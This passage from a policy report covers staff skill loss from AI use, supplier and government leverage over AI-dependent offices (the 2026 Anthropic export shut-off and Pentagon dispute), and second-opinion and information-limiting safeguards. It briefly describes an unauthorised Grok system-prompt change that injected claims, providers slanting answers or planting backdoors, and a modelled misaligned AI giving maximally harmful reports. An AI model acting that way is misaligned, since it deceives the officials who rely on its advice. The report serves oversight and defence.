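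This was an observational study of past records from two periods. After the system arrived, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI, but nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without it. Other changes could therefore explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme at about the same time, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were also slightly younger, although adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. With the AI switched on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the original 28.4. This smaller drop could be due to chance, but it suggests that the patients or the workload may have changed as well as the doctors.

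*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also relays the criticism that other measures did not significantly decline. The criticism is fair for advanced adenomas, whose number per examination stayed the same. It is weaker for adenomas overall, because their number per examination fell by about a fifth, in line with the main result, and the study was too small to rule out chance as the cause.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found no loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 per cent of patients before the period and 30.0 per cent after it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse while they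 were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The experienced Norwegians also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The Norwegian study had no randomised comparison group either.

An office that uses a chatbot on most days is more like the Polish centres. If the Norwegian explanation is right, its staff would recover some time after losing the system, but a government might have to make important decisions before then.

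### From fractions to political judgement

No experiment on skill loss among ministers, legislators or voters appears to have been published. There are no long randomised studies either. Trattner describes a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months and estimated that AI raised their homework scores but lowered their closed-book exam results. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so the estimates depend on assumptions about how students who adopted it at different times would have done without it. AI researchers also pay the subject little attention. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found none on skill loss.

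The research closest to political judgement concerns false news. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had people judge news items over four weeks and discuss the evidence with an AI system. The discussions improved participants' judgements by 21 per cent at the time, but their ability to spot false items without help fell by 15.3 per cent over the four weeks. As Trattner points out, the study did not follow a group without AI over the same period, so boredom could also explain the decline.

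A fraction problem has one right answer and a fixed procedure, and a participant who forgets the procedure fails at once. An official deciding between heat pumps and insulation, by contrast, has to read conflicting studies, do some arithmetic, notice what is missing, remember why the last scheme failed and guess how the opposition will react. The experiments give some evidence about the reading and the arithmetic, and perhaps about the willingness to keep working at a hard problem, but almost none about memory of past failures or the ability to guess how opponents will react.

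Political officials may lose less skill because they have years of experience and argue with colleagues every day, whether or not they use a chatbot. But they may lose more because they get little feedback, since a policy may take ten years to fail. According to Maier and colleagues, the high-school students didn't notice their own decline even though they had an exam to reveal it. Junior staff are probably at greater risk than ministers, because they may never acquire the skills.

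Ministers have always relied on other people, and one who has left the costings to civil servants for twenty years may be no better at them than one who leaves them to a chatbot. It matters more whether anyone in the office can still do them. An office can let some skills go, such as formatting tables, if a system does the work reliably and rival products do it equally well. But it should protect the skills it needs to judge advice and to keep working if the service stops.

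### An unaided exercise

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no proven remedy for skill loss yet. But an office can check whether its staff are losing skills by having them regularly do a random sample of their work without AI. They should keep their usual files, colleagues and ordinary web search, but not the AI summaries that many search engines now show. The office should choose the tasks, since staff would otherwise pick the easy ones. It should also warn staff in advance, so that surprise doesn't distort the measure of their ability.

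The tasks must be new, or the exercise will test memory. They should also be about equally difficult each time. To arrange this, the office can prepare two sets, give half the staff one set now and the other next time, and reverse the order for everyone else. Two reviewers who don't know which memos involved AI can then score them against a list written beforehand. The list might include whether the facts are right, the memo covers the main options, the costing is within 10 per cent of a checked figure and the conclusion follows. The office should also record the time taken and any unfinished tasks, because speed fell in the logic puzzles but accuracy did not.

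In one task, staff should check an AI-written memo in which the organisers have planted mistakes, such as an outdated price, an omitted option and a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. This is the most direct test of whether staff could catch bad advice.

Suppose an office has 20 staff. Every quarter, each of them does three half-day tasks without the system and checks one memo containing five planted mistakes. Reviewers also score 60 ordinary memos that staff wrote with the system.

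| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable memos, with the system | 53 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Acceptable memos, unaided | 48 of 60 | 39 of 60 |
| Planted mistakes caught | 70 of 100 | 52 of 100 |

The share of acceptable unaided memos has fallen from 80 to 65 per cent, although the office would seem to be improving to someone who read only the ordinary memos. The 95 per cent interval for this fall runs from about −1 to 31 points, so a single pair of quarters is not quite enough to rule out chance. If two quarters at the start and two a year later gave the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 4 to 26 points. The drop in mistakes caught, from 70 to 52 per cent, is already fairly clear, with an interval of roughly 5 to 31 points. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because someone who misses one mistake is more likely to miss the next.

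Trattner distinguishes what a system contributes now, measured by the gap between work with and without it, from the effect of past use on what people can do later. The gap is not itself a reason for concern. In the example, the initial 8-point gap shows only that the system was useful, while the fall in unaided work is the reason for concern. Before blaming the system, the office should look at staff who seldom use it. If their rate also fell from 80 to 65 per cent, the tasks have probably become harder.

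An office should set its limits before the first exercise. A reasonable rule is to act if unaided scores stay more than 10 points below the starting level for two quarters running, or if staff miss more than half of the planted mistakes. It should also act if too few people can do an essential task unaided to keep the office running for a month. The half-day tasks take 30 of about 1,200 working days a quarter, or 2.5 per cent of staff time, and much of that time produces memos the office needed anyway. An office that adopted its system long ago has no true starting level, but it can still apply the last two limits and use new recruits who have used AI less as a rough comparison.

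If the results cross a limit, the office can first change what staff ask for. Staff can write their own draft and ask the system to find the draft's weakest point or, before asking for a recommendation, ask which considerations they have missed. The next quarter's exercise will show whether this has helped.

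## Judging who could use the dependence as leverage

An office whose staff do badly in the unaided exercise can't easily stop using its AI system. Anyone who can change the system, switch it off or raise its price therefore has leverage over the office. The office should work out who these parties are, what each could do and what each might want in return.

### What capture means

The theory of capture comes from the study of regulators. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them, and that it mainly benefits them. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938. Companies tend to win fights over regulation because each has a lot at stake, while the public's losses are spread across many people.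 If a rule costs 50 million households 10 dollars a year each and the money goes to five companies, each company gains 100 million dollars a year. The companies will lobby hard for the rule, but very few households will put time into opposing it.

In Stigler's theory, companies repay politicians with votes and money. Later economists also considered who holds the information. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991) modelled a legislature that relies on a regulator to discover a company's true costs. The company profits as long as the legislature doesn't know them, so it is willing to pay the regulator to keep quiet. Nolan McCarty's *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* describes a problem that can arise without payment. When a subject is so complex that few people outside the industry understand it, regulators have to get their knowledge from the industry, and policy tends to favour the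 industry.

A ministry that writes its briefs with an AI system depends on the provider for information about many subjects, while a bank regulator depends on banks mostly for information about banking. The AI provider could affect how officials understand banking, farming and the regulation of AI, because the same system summarises the evidence on all three.

Capture is easy to allege but hard to prove. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, want anyone who alleges it to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and worked for it. A lenient AI law doesn't prove capture, because a minister may sincerely think it is the best law. Requiring proof of intent is probably too strict for AI advice, because a minister who depends on a supplier can favour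 it without being asked. The other two requirements are still reasonable.

### Four routes to leverage

| Who has the leverage | Over whom | What they could do | Closest known case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier | A government that uses its system | Raise the price, change the system or withdraw it | None in which a supplier is known to have won a policy favour this way |
| A government | A supplier, and through it every other user | Ban the supplier, cancel contracts or restrict its products | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic |
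| One state | Users in another state | Cut off access | The US export-control order of June 2026 |
| An intruder | The supplier and all its users | Alter the model or system prompt, or shut the service down | An unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt |

The last case is from May 2025, when Grok inserted claims about South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, which suggests that someone had bypassed the company's own review. An outside intruder could do the same. Intruders are a particular worry because they don't risk losing customers or their reputation, as a provider does when it slants its answers.

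For each party on the list, an office should ask how quickly that party could act, whether anyone would notice, and what the office would have to do next. Two disputes from 2026 show how different the answers can be.

### The June 2026 shut-off

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, wherever they were, access to its Mythos and Fable models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, and it disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone the same day.

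According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, a US company had told senior officials that researchers could get round the models' safeguards. Anyone who did so could have used the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other AI models. The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. Private letters are normal in export control. The Commerce Department often uses them to stop chip sales to particular customers in China, but a letter that covered every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

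The department relied on two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other requires a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers it new to treat an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Treating use of a model over the internet as an export was also new, since the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it.

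The order made no exception for allies. A civil servant in Ottawa or Berlin needed the same licence as an officer of Russian military intelligence. An allied government that had built its work around Fable 5 had no say in the decision and could not read the letter to find out what would satisfy the Americans.

On 26 June, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Both models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 *Lawfare* article that describes the resulting arrangements as licensing in practice.

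Ordinary users therefore lost Fable 5 for 19 days. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so many users could switch to one of those or to a rival's. Someone who wanted a letter shortened lost only a few minutes, but an office that had spent weeks testing Fable 5 for slant and hidden loyalties could not apply its results to the replacement. One Fable 5 customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority.

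American users lost access too, although the order was not aimed at them. Any congressional office that used Fable 5 would have lost it because of a decision by the executive branch, which Congress is supposed to oversee. So a government can affect every user of a model by pressuring its supplier.

There is no sign that the US government wanted a concession from anyone abroad, and its stated worry about hacking was plausible. Just Security notes speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon, and says the Commerce Department could have ended the speculation by explaining the threat. The episode still shows that a government can switch off a leading model worldwide in a day, and that a future government with worse motives could do the same.

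### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In March 2025, the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, began using a special version called Claude Gov. Its usage policy permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department did not then regard these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

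That autumn, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the people who wrote existing law had not foreseen the surveillance that AI makes possible. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

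Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Hegseth said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and cut it off from the department's partners. Alternatively, the department might treat Anthropic as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

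Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, but gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. In the first week of March, Hegseth signed a formal designation, and the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days.

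Civilian agencies moved faster. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of that week. The health department told its employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" only after the ban had been announced, though that work is better started earlier.

The government's leverage went far beyond the value of the contract. Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. Few suppliers would risk such losses to defend two clauses in a usage policy.

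### Two courts and a dissent

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before imposing them. The designation also broke the law it was based on, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The department was still free to buy its AI from other companies.

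The government based its justification on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael warned that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude running on the department's systems. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

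Lin doubted that officials sincerely feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "we are very close here". The government later worked with Anthropic on using Mythos, which would be odd if it believed the company might poison its own software.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one (No. 26-1049).

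Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in the continued use of Claude. The governing law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority considered Anthropic's intentions irrelevant, though it did not doubt they were noble. It accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch. But Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each new version in training, and the department could not be expected to use AI systems "trapped in amber".

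Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" means deliberate subversion by deception, because it appears in the statute alongside terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. Henderson warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

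The rulings are partly compatible, because the 2018 law defines risk more broadly than the law Lin applied, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But they conflict over free speech. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

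CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a means of coercing contractors. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential military software keeps control over its lawful uses. The department had some grounds for that worry. Michael said that Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its restrictions, and commanders would not want to depend on such a call during an operation. The worry is a good reason to choose another supplier, but not to forbid contractors from buying Claude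 for unrelated work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

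### Control that neither side could observe

Each side in this dispute feared something it could not see. For the department, it was what Anthropic would train into the next version of Claude. The department could test each version before using it, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why such tests would not be enough. One possible explanation is that even thousands of clean tests can miss rare misbehaviour, but that is equally true of every other supplier's model, so it was no reason to single out Anthropic.

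Anthropic could not see the department's prompts. Its two prohibitions were contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. If an official had used Claude to track Americans on a large scale, Anthropic might never have known. Each side would have had to rely on the other's promise, and by February 2026 each had reasons to doubt that promise.

The dispute also shows that leverage depends on where a model runs. In June, Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone in a day because users reached it through a service that Anthropic controlled. It could not switch off the copies on the department's systems, which stay as they are until someone replaces them. A government that holds a fixed copy is protected from a sudden shut-off, but it still has to go back to the supplier for every improvement.

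### What a supplier can charge for not leaving

Suppose a ministry wants to renew its contract with an AI supplier. Moving to a rival would cost 5 million in migration, which includes transferring archives, retraining staff and repeating the tests. It would also cost 3 million in lost work, for example if 100 staff each lost 60 working days worth 500 a day. If the rival's product is equally good and costs the same, the ministry saves money by staying as long as the supplier's extra demands are worth less than

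5 million + 3 million = 8 million

Above that limit, leaving is cheaper. If the rival would save the ministry 2 million over the life of the contract, the limit falls to 6 million. If staff have lost skills and would need twice as long to recover them, the limit rises to 11 million.

The supplier may get less than the full 8 million, because it also loses something if the ministry leaves. Suppose it makes 2 million in profit on the contract at the normal price. If the two sides split the gains from staying together equally, the supplier adds 3 million to the price. Each side is then 5 million better off than if the ministry had left.

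Unlike an overcharge, a policy favour doesn't appear in the accounts. Suppose the supplier wants to be exempt from a new rule on independent audits. The exemption would cost the public five times as much as switching suppliers, 40 million in all, but the minister expects it to cause only as much trouble as losing 2 million from the budget. To the minister, the favour is therefore much cheaper than switching. The supplier doesn't have to ask for it. A minister who knows that the contract is up for renewal and that the rule is on next week's agenda can make the connection alone, and then there is no threat for an investigator to find.

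The limit of 8 million applies only if the ministry can leave at all. Second Sight sold the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave some blind people limited artificial vision. In 2022, Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that the company had stopped making the device in 2019 and come close to shutting down in 2020. More than 350 people were left with an implant that might be impossible to repair or replace. No rival could take over the hardware in their eyes, and removing it meant surgery. The company had run short of money and was not using its patients' dependence to extract anything from them. A government office can replace a chatbot much more easily than a patient can replace an implant, but it too should consider what happens if its supplier fails.

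### Cheap first years and free Chinese models

US federal agencies got their first AI contracts almost free. In 2025, the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies, announced deals in which OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1 for a year, Google charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI charged 42 cents. Anthropic's offer covered Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch.

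A supplier can sensibly offer low introductory prices if it expects customers to find leaving expensive. In the example, if the normal price is 4 million a year, a free first year costs the supplier 4 million in revenue, but it could later recover up to 8 million because of the ministry's switching cost. The economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer call this pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs". They point out that it need not leave buyers worse off overall, because suppliers compete for customers by offering larger discounts at the start. This is less reassuring for a government, because the official who gets credit for the discount may have moved to another job before prices rise, and the price doesn't include any policy favours the supplier receives as repayment.

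Suppliers also have innocent reasons to set low prices, such as getting their products tried and gaining publicity from a government contract. Because several companies made similar offers at once, an agency could keep two systems for a few dollars. The offers are not evidence of a plan to exploit anyone, but they are a reason to estimate the cost of leaving before accepting.

Chinese models with openly available weights raise the same question for companies. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on these models, which The Record describes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. American firms are adopting the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. They call the trend a security risk,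 warn that removing the models later would take years, and recommend barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to build up its own open models.

The warning about removal is a sound argument about switching costs. But a Chinese developer has less leverage over a company that has downloaded its model than a provider has over the users of an online service. The developer can't switch off the copy or raise its price. It could still have hidden a backdoor or a loyalty in the weights, and the company will want the model's next version. For a European ministry, an American service carries the risk of a shut-off like the one in June, while a downloaded Chinese model carries more risk of something planted in advance. Which risk is worse depends on whether the ministry uses the system for daily operations or for advice on relations with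 China.

### Where there is evidence of capture

The best evidence of leverage concerns governments and their suppliers. A federal judge found that the US government had used its power to punish the AI company Anthropic for its public statements, and the government's own posts and memoranda are part of the record. Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite the pressure, which may have worked better on other companies. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department on the day of the ban. Neither fact shows that anyone gave in to pressure, since those companies may have had fewer objections.

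The dispute was also about what the military could do with Claude, not about what Claude told its users. No public evidence shows that a government has forced an American provider to slant its answers in the government's favour. The worry that a provider might do so without being asked is still only an inference from incentives. The dispute strengthens that inference, because a company that has watched a competitor face losing billions has a strong reason to avoid annoying the same officials.

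Evidence that suppliers have captured governments is weaker still. There is no known case of a minister changing a policy because the ministry could not do without its AI supplier. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of these contracts are new and a policy change made to please a supplier would leave little trace. AI companies do lobby governments, but so do companies that have no government contracts, so lobbying alone does not show that a supplier is using dependence as leverage.

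The Pentagon case is some evidence against the fear that AI suppliers will have power over their customers. The department valued Claude highly enough to consider compelling Anthropic to provide it, and Hegseth spoke of its "exquisite capabilities". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which is the opposite of exploiting its dependence. The department chose to leave and gave itself six months to do so. But the department is one of the largest buyers in the world. A town council or a small country could not threaten a provider with the loss of billions, and the provider might not much care whether it stayed.

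Researchers could look for supplier capture by following legislators' offices before and after they adopt an AI system. Suppose support for amendments that favour the supplier rises from 40 to 55 per cent in 100 offices that adopt its system, and from 40 to 50 per cent in 100 similar offices that don't. The extra 5 points would be the estimated effect of adoption, but with so few offices, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. To detect a subtle effect, researchers would need many more offices, or documents showing that someone considered the supplier's interests.

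Competition, open weights and courts all limit leverage, but none does so reliably. The Treasury's quick departure shows that an agency can drop a supplier within days when it has to, but it is weak evidence of what switching costs, because the agency was obeying an order. One of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model to keep serving the US Food and Drug Administration. Open weights protect users from losing access to a model, but not from faults already in it. Judge Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic 17 days after it sued, but the D.C. Circuit left the parallel designation in place. The matter was still unsettled more than eight months later.

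Switching suppliers also protects users only from the supplier they leave. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are all subject to US export controls. A foreign ministry that moves from one to another can negotiate its next price from a stronger position, but the Commerce Department could still cut it off from all four by sending each company a letter. Keeping a second supplier reduces that risk only if the same government cannot cut off both.

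## Arranging advice so that one system cannot steer a decision

A second supplier is useful even when nobody threatens to cut off the first, because an office can put the same question to both systems and look into any disagreement. The office can also limit what it tells a system, write down its own view before asking, keep records, or run a model on its own machines. Each safeguard has drawbacks, and none prevents every failure.

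### Asking a second system

Suppose two systems each get 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1 per cent of questions, and the second would catch 90 per cent of the first's errors by disagreeing. In practice, AI systems tend to go wrong on the same questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of questions that both systems get wrong is

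p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two systems each have an error rate of 10 per cent and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4 per cent, of questions. The second system is therefore right on only 36 per cent of the questions the first gets wrong.

Over 1,000 questions, the two systems would disagree 72 times. Each would be wrong in 36 of these cases, and somebody would have to find out which one was wrong each time. They would also agree on 64 wrong answers. When the systems agree, they have a 6.9 per cent chance of being wrong, not much better than the 10 per cent for one system alone. Someone who assumed independent errors would put the chance at 1.2 per cent. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, call this mistake correlation neglect, in which people treat related sources as independent and become overconfident.

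Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation between errors for 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For models from different families, the correlation was 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. When Chen asked one model the same questions repeatedly, the correlation was 0.80. The table applies the formula to these figures, again with error rates of 10 per cent.

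| Second opinion from | Correlation | Both wrong | First system's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fully independent system | 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| Another family's model, harder test | 0.38 | 4.4% | 56% |
| Another family's model, easier tests | 0.46 | 5.1% | 49% |
| The same model, asked again | 0.80 | 8.2% | 18% |

A second system that catches half of the first one's errors is well worth a few minutes. But these tests had definite answers, whereas policy questions often involve predictions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) found that the squared errors of six models' forecasts had a correlation of 0.42 for events before the models' training ended and 0.62 for later events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between three older models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. Spiro's measure probably overstates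 the problem, because it counts shared uncertainty as shared error. For example, two forecasters who always said 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors.

Spiro's results also support asking people. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus produced a combined forecast with about half the average squared error of the best of the three models. Newer models may have closed that gap, but informed people are still likely to make different mistakes from a chatbot, as long as they haven't consulted one first.

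Open-ended questions may be even harder to check this way. Chen gave models 79 science questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. At least one model got each multiple-choice question right, but all the models failed on the same ten open-ended questions. The open-ended form was harder for each model individually, which explains some of the difference.

Models show signs of becoming more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios and found that the more capable ones departed from the underlying values in more similar ways. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*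 (2026) argues that any two answers to the same request will look somewhat alike. The 2026 paper also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so an office can vary its questions as well as its systems.

### Why adding more systems helps less

If n systems are equally accurate and each pair has an error correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent systems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models with an average error correlation of 0.39, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent models. On 5.1 per cent of the items, all nine were wrong.

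A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time and often outvoted those that were right. An office should therefore read the minority answer before dismissing it.

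Choosing a system from a different company is not enough either. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models, using simple classifiers that read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind of classifier, that share rose slightly. The second system's accuracy also matters, because a weak system may add little even if it is different.

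People also find it hard to resist a unanimous panel. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had participants predict, among other things, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers that were each right 70 per cent of the time, and answered again. On the income task, participants were right 70.6 per cent of the time with one adviser and 73.7 per cent with three, but five advisers were not clearly better than one. Participants who had first been right kept their answer only 21 per cent of the time when all three advisers gave the wrong answer, compared with 60 per cent when one of the three dissented. The advisers were simple statistical models with explanations written by GPT-4o, but there is little reason to expect people to resist fluent chatbots more easily.

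An office can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It can give both systems a claim and its opposite in separate conversations, such as "heat pumps save more carbon per pound than insulation" and "heat pumps save less". A system that accepts both is wrong about at least one. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two systems both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in six of these they also both accept the true one. The check exposes those six but misses the other four, in which the systems consistently take the wrong side.

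These correlations all describe ordinary errors. If an operator has told its system to favour a sponsor, or a provider has planted a loyalty, there is no particular reason to expect a rival's system to make the same recommendation. A second system is therefore a better defence against manipulation than against inherited error. This defence fails if both products run on the same model or retrieve the same planted web pages. A disagreement caused by manipulation will look like any other, so an office without time to investigate all 72 disagreements should start with those where one answer would benefit someone with influence over the system.

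### Limiting what the adviser knows

An adviser who knows less about a decision has fewer ways to steer it, but can also help less. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models this tradeoff for someone who cannot tell whether an AI is on their side.

In the model, a hospital decides whom to treat. It gains 1 for each patient it treats who needs the treatment, loses 1 for each it treats who doesn't, and gets 0 for each it doesn't treat. Past records show how many patients need the treatment, but not which ones. The hospital chooses which facts about patients the AI may use, and the AI reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment. An aligned AI reports the truth. A misaligned AI tries to do as much harm as possible, but its report has to fit the hospital's records or the hospital would notice.

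Suppose 40 patients in 100 need the treatment, and the hospital tells the AI which 40 patients have a certain marker in their blood. In the best case, the patients with the marker are exactly those who need treatment, an aligned AI reports this, and the hospital gains 40. A misaligned AI could instead report that none of those 40 need treatment but that two-thirds of the other 60 do. That also makes 40 patients in total, so the report fits the records. The hospital would then treat the 60, none of whom need it, and lose 60. Without the AI, it would treat nobody and get 0.

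The hospital could instead let the AI use only a rarer marker, which just under 20 patients have. The AI could then improve the hospital's result by at most about 20 if it is aligned, or worsen it by at most about 20 if it is misaligned. A misaligned AI could no longer argue for treating everyone without the marker. That group has more than 80 patients, and at least half of them would have to need treatment to justify treating them all, but the records show only 40 patients who do.

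The table gives the average result per 100 patients, assuming that an aligned AI achieves the best case and a misaligned one the worst.

| Chance that the AI is misaligned | Common marker (40 patients) | Rare marker (just under 20) | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +30 | +16 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| 60% | −20 | −4 | 0 |

In this example, the hospital should share the common marker if the chance of misalignment is below a third, the rare marker if it is between a third and a half, and nothing if it is higher. When fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment, sharing the rare marker loses its advantage. As the AI learns more, gains and losses then grow at the same rate, so on average it is best to share everything useful if the AI is more likely aligned than not, and nothing otherwise.

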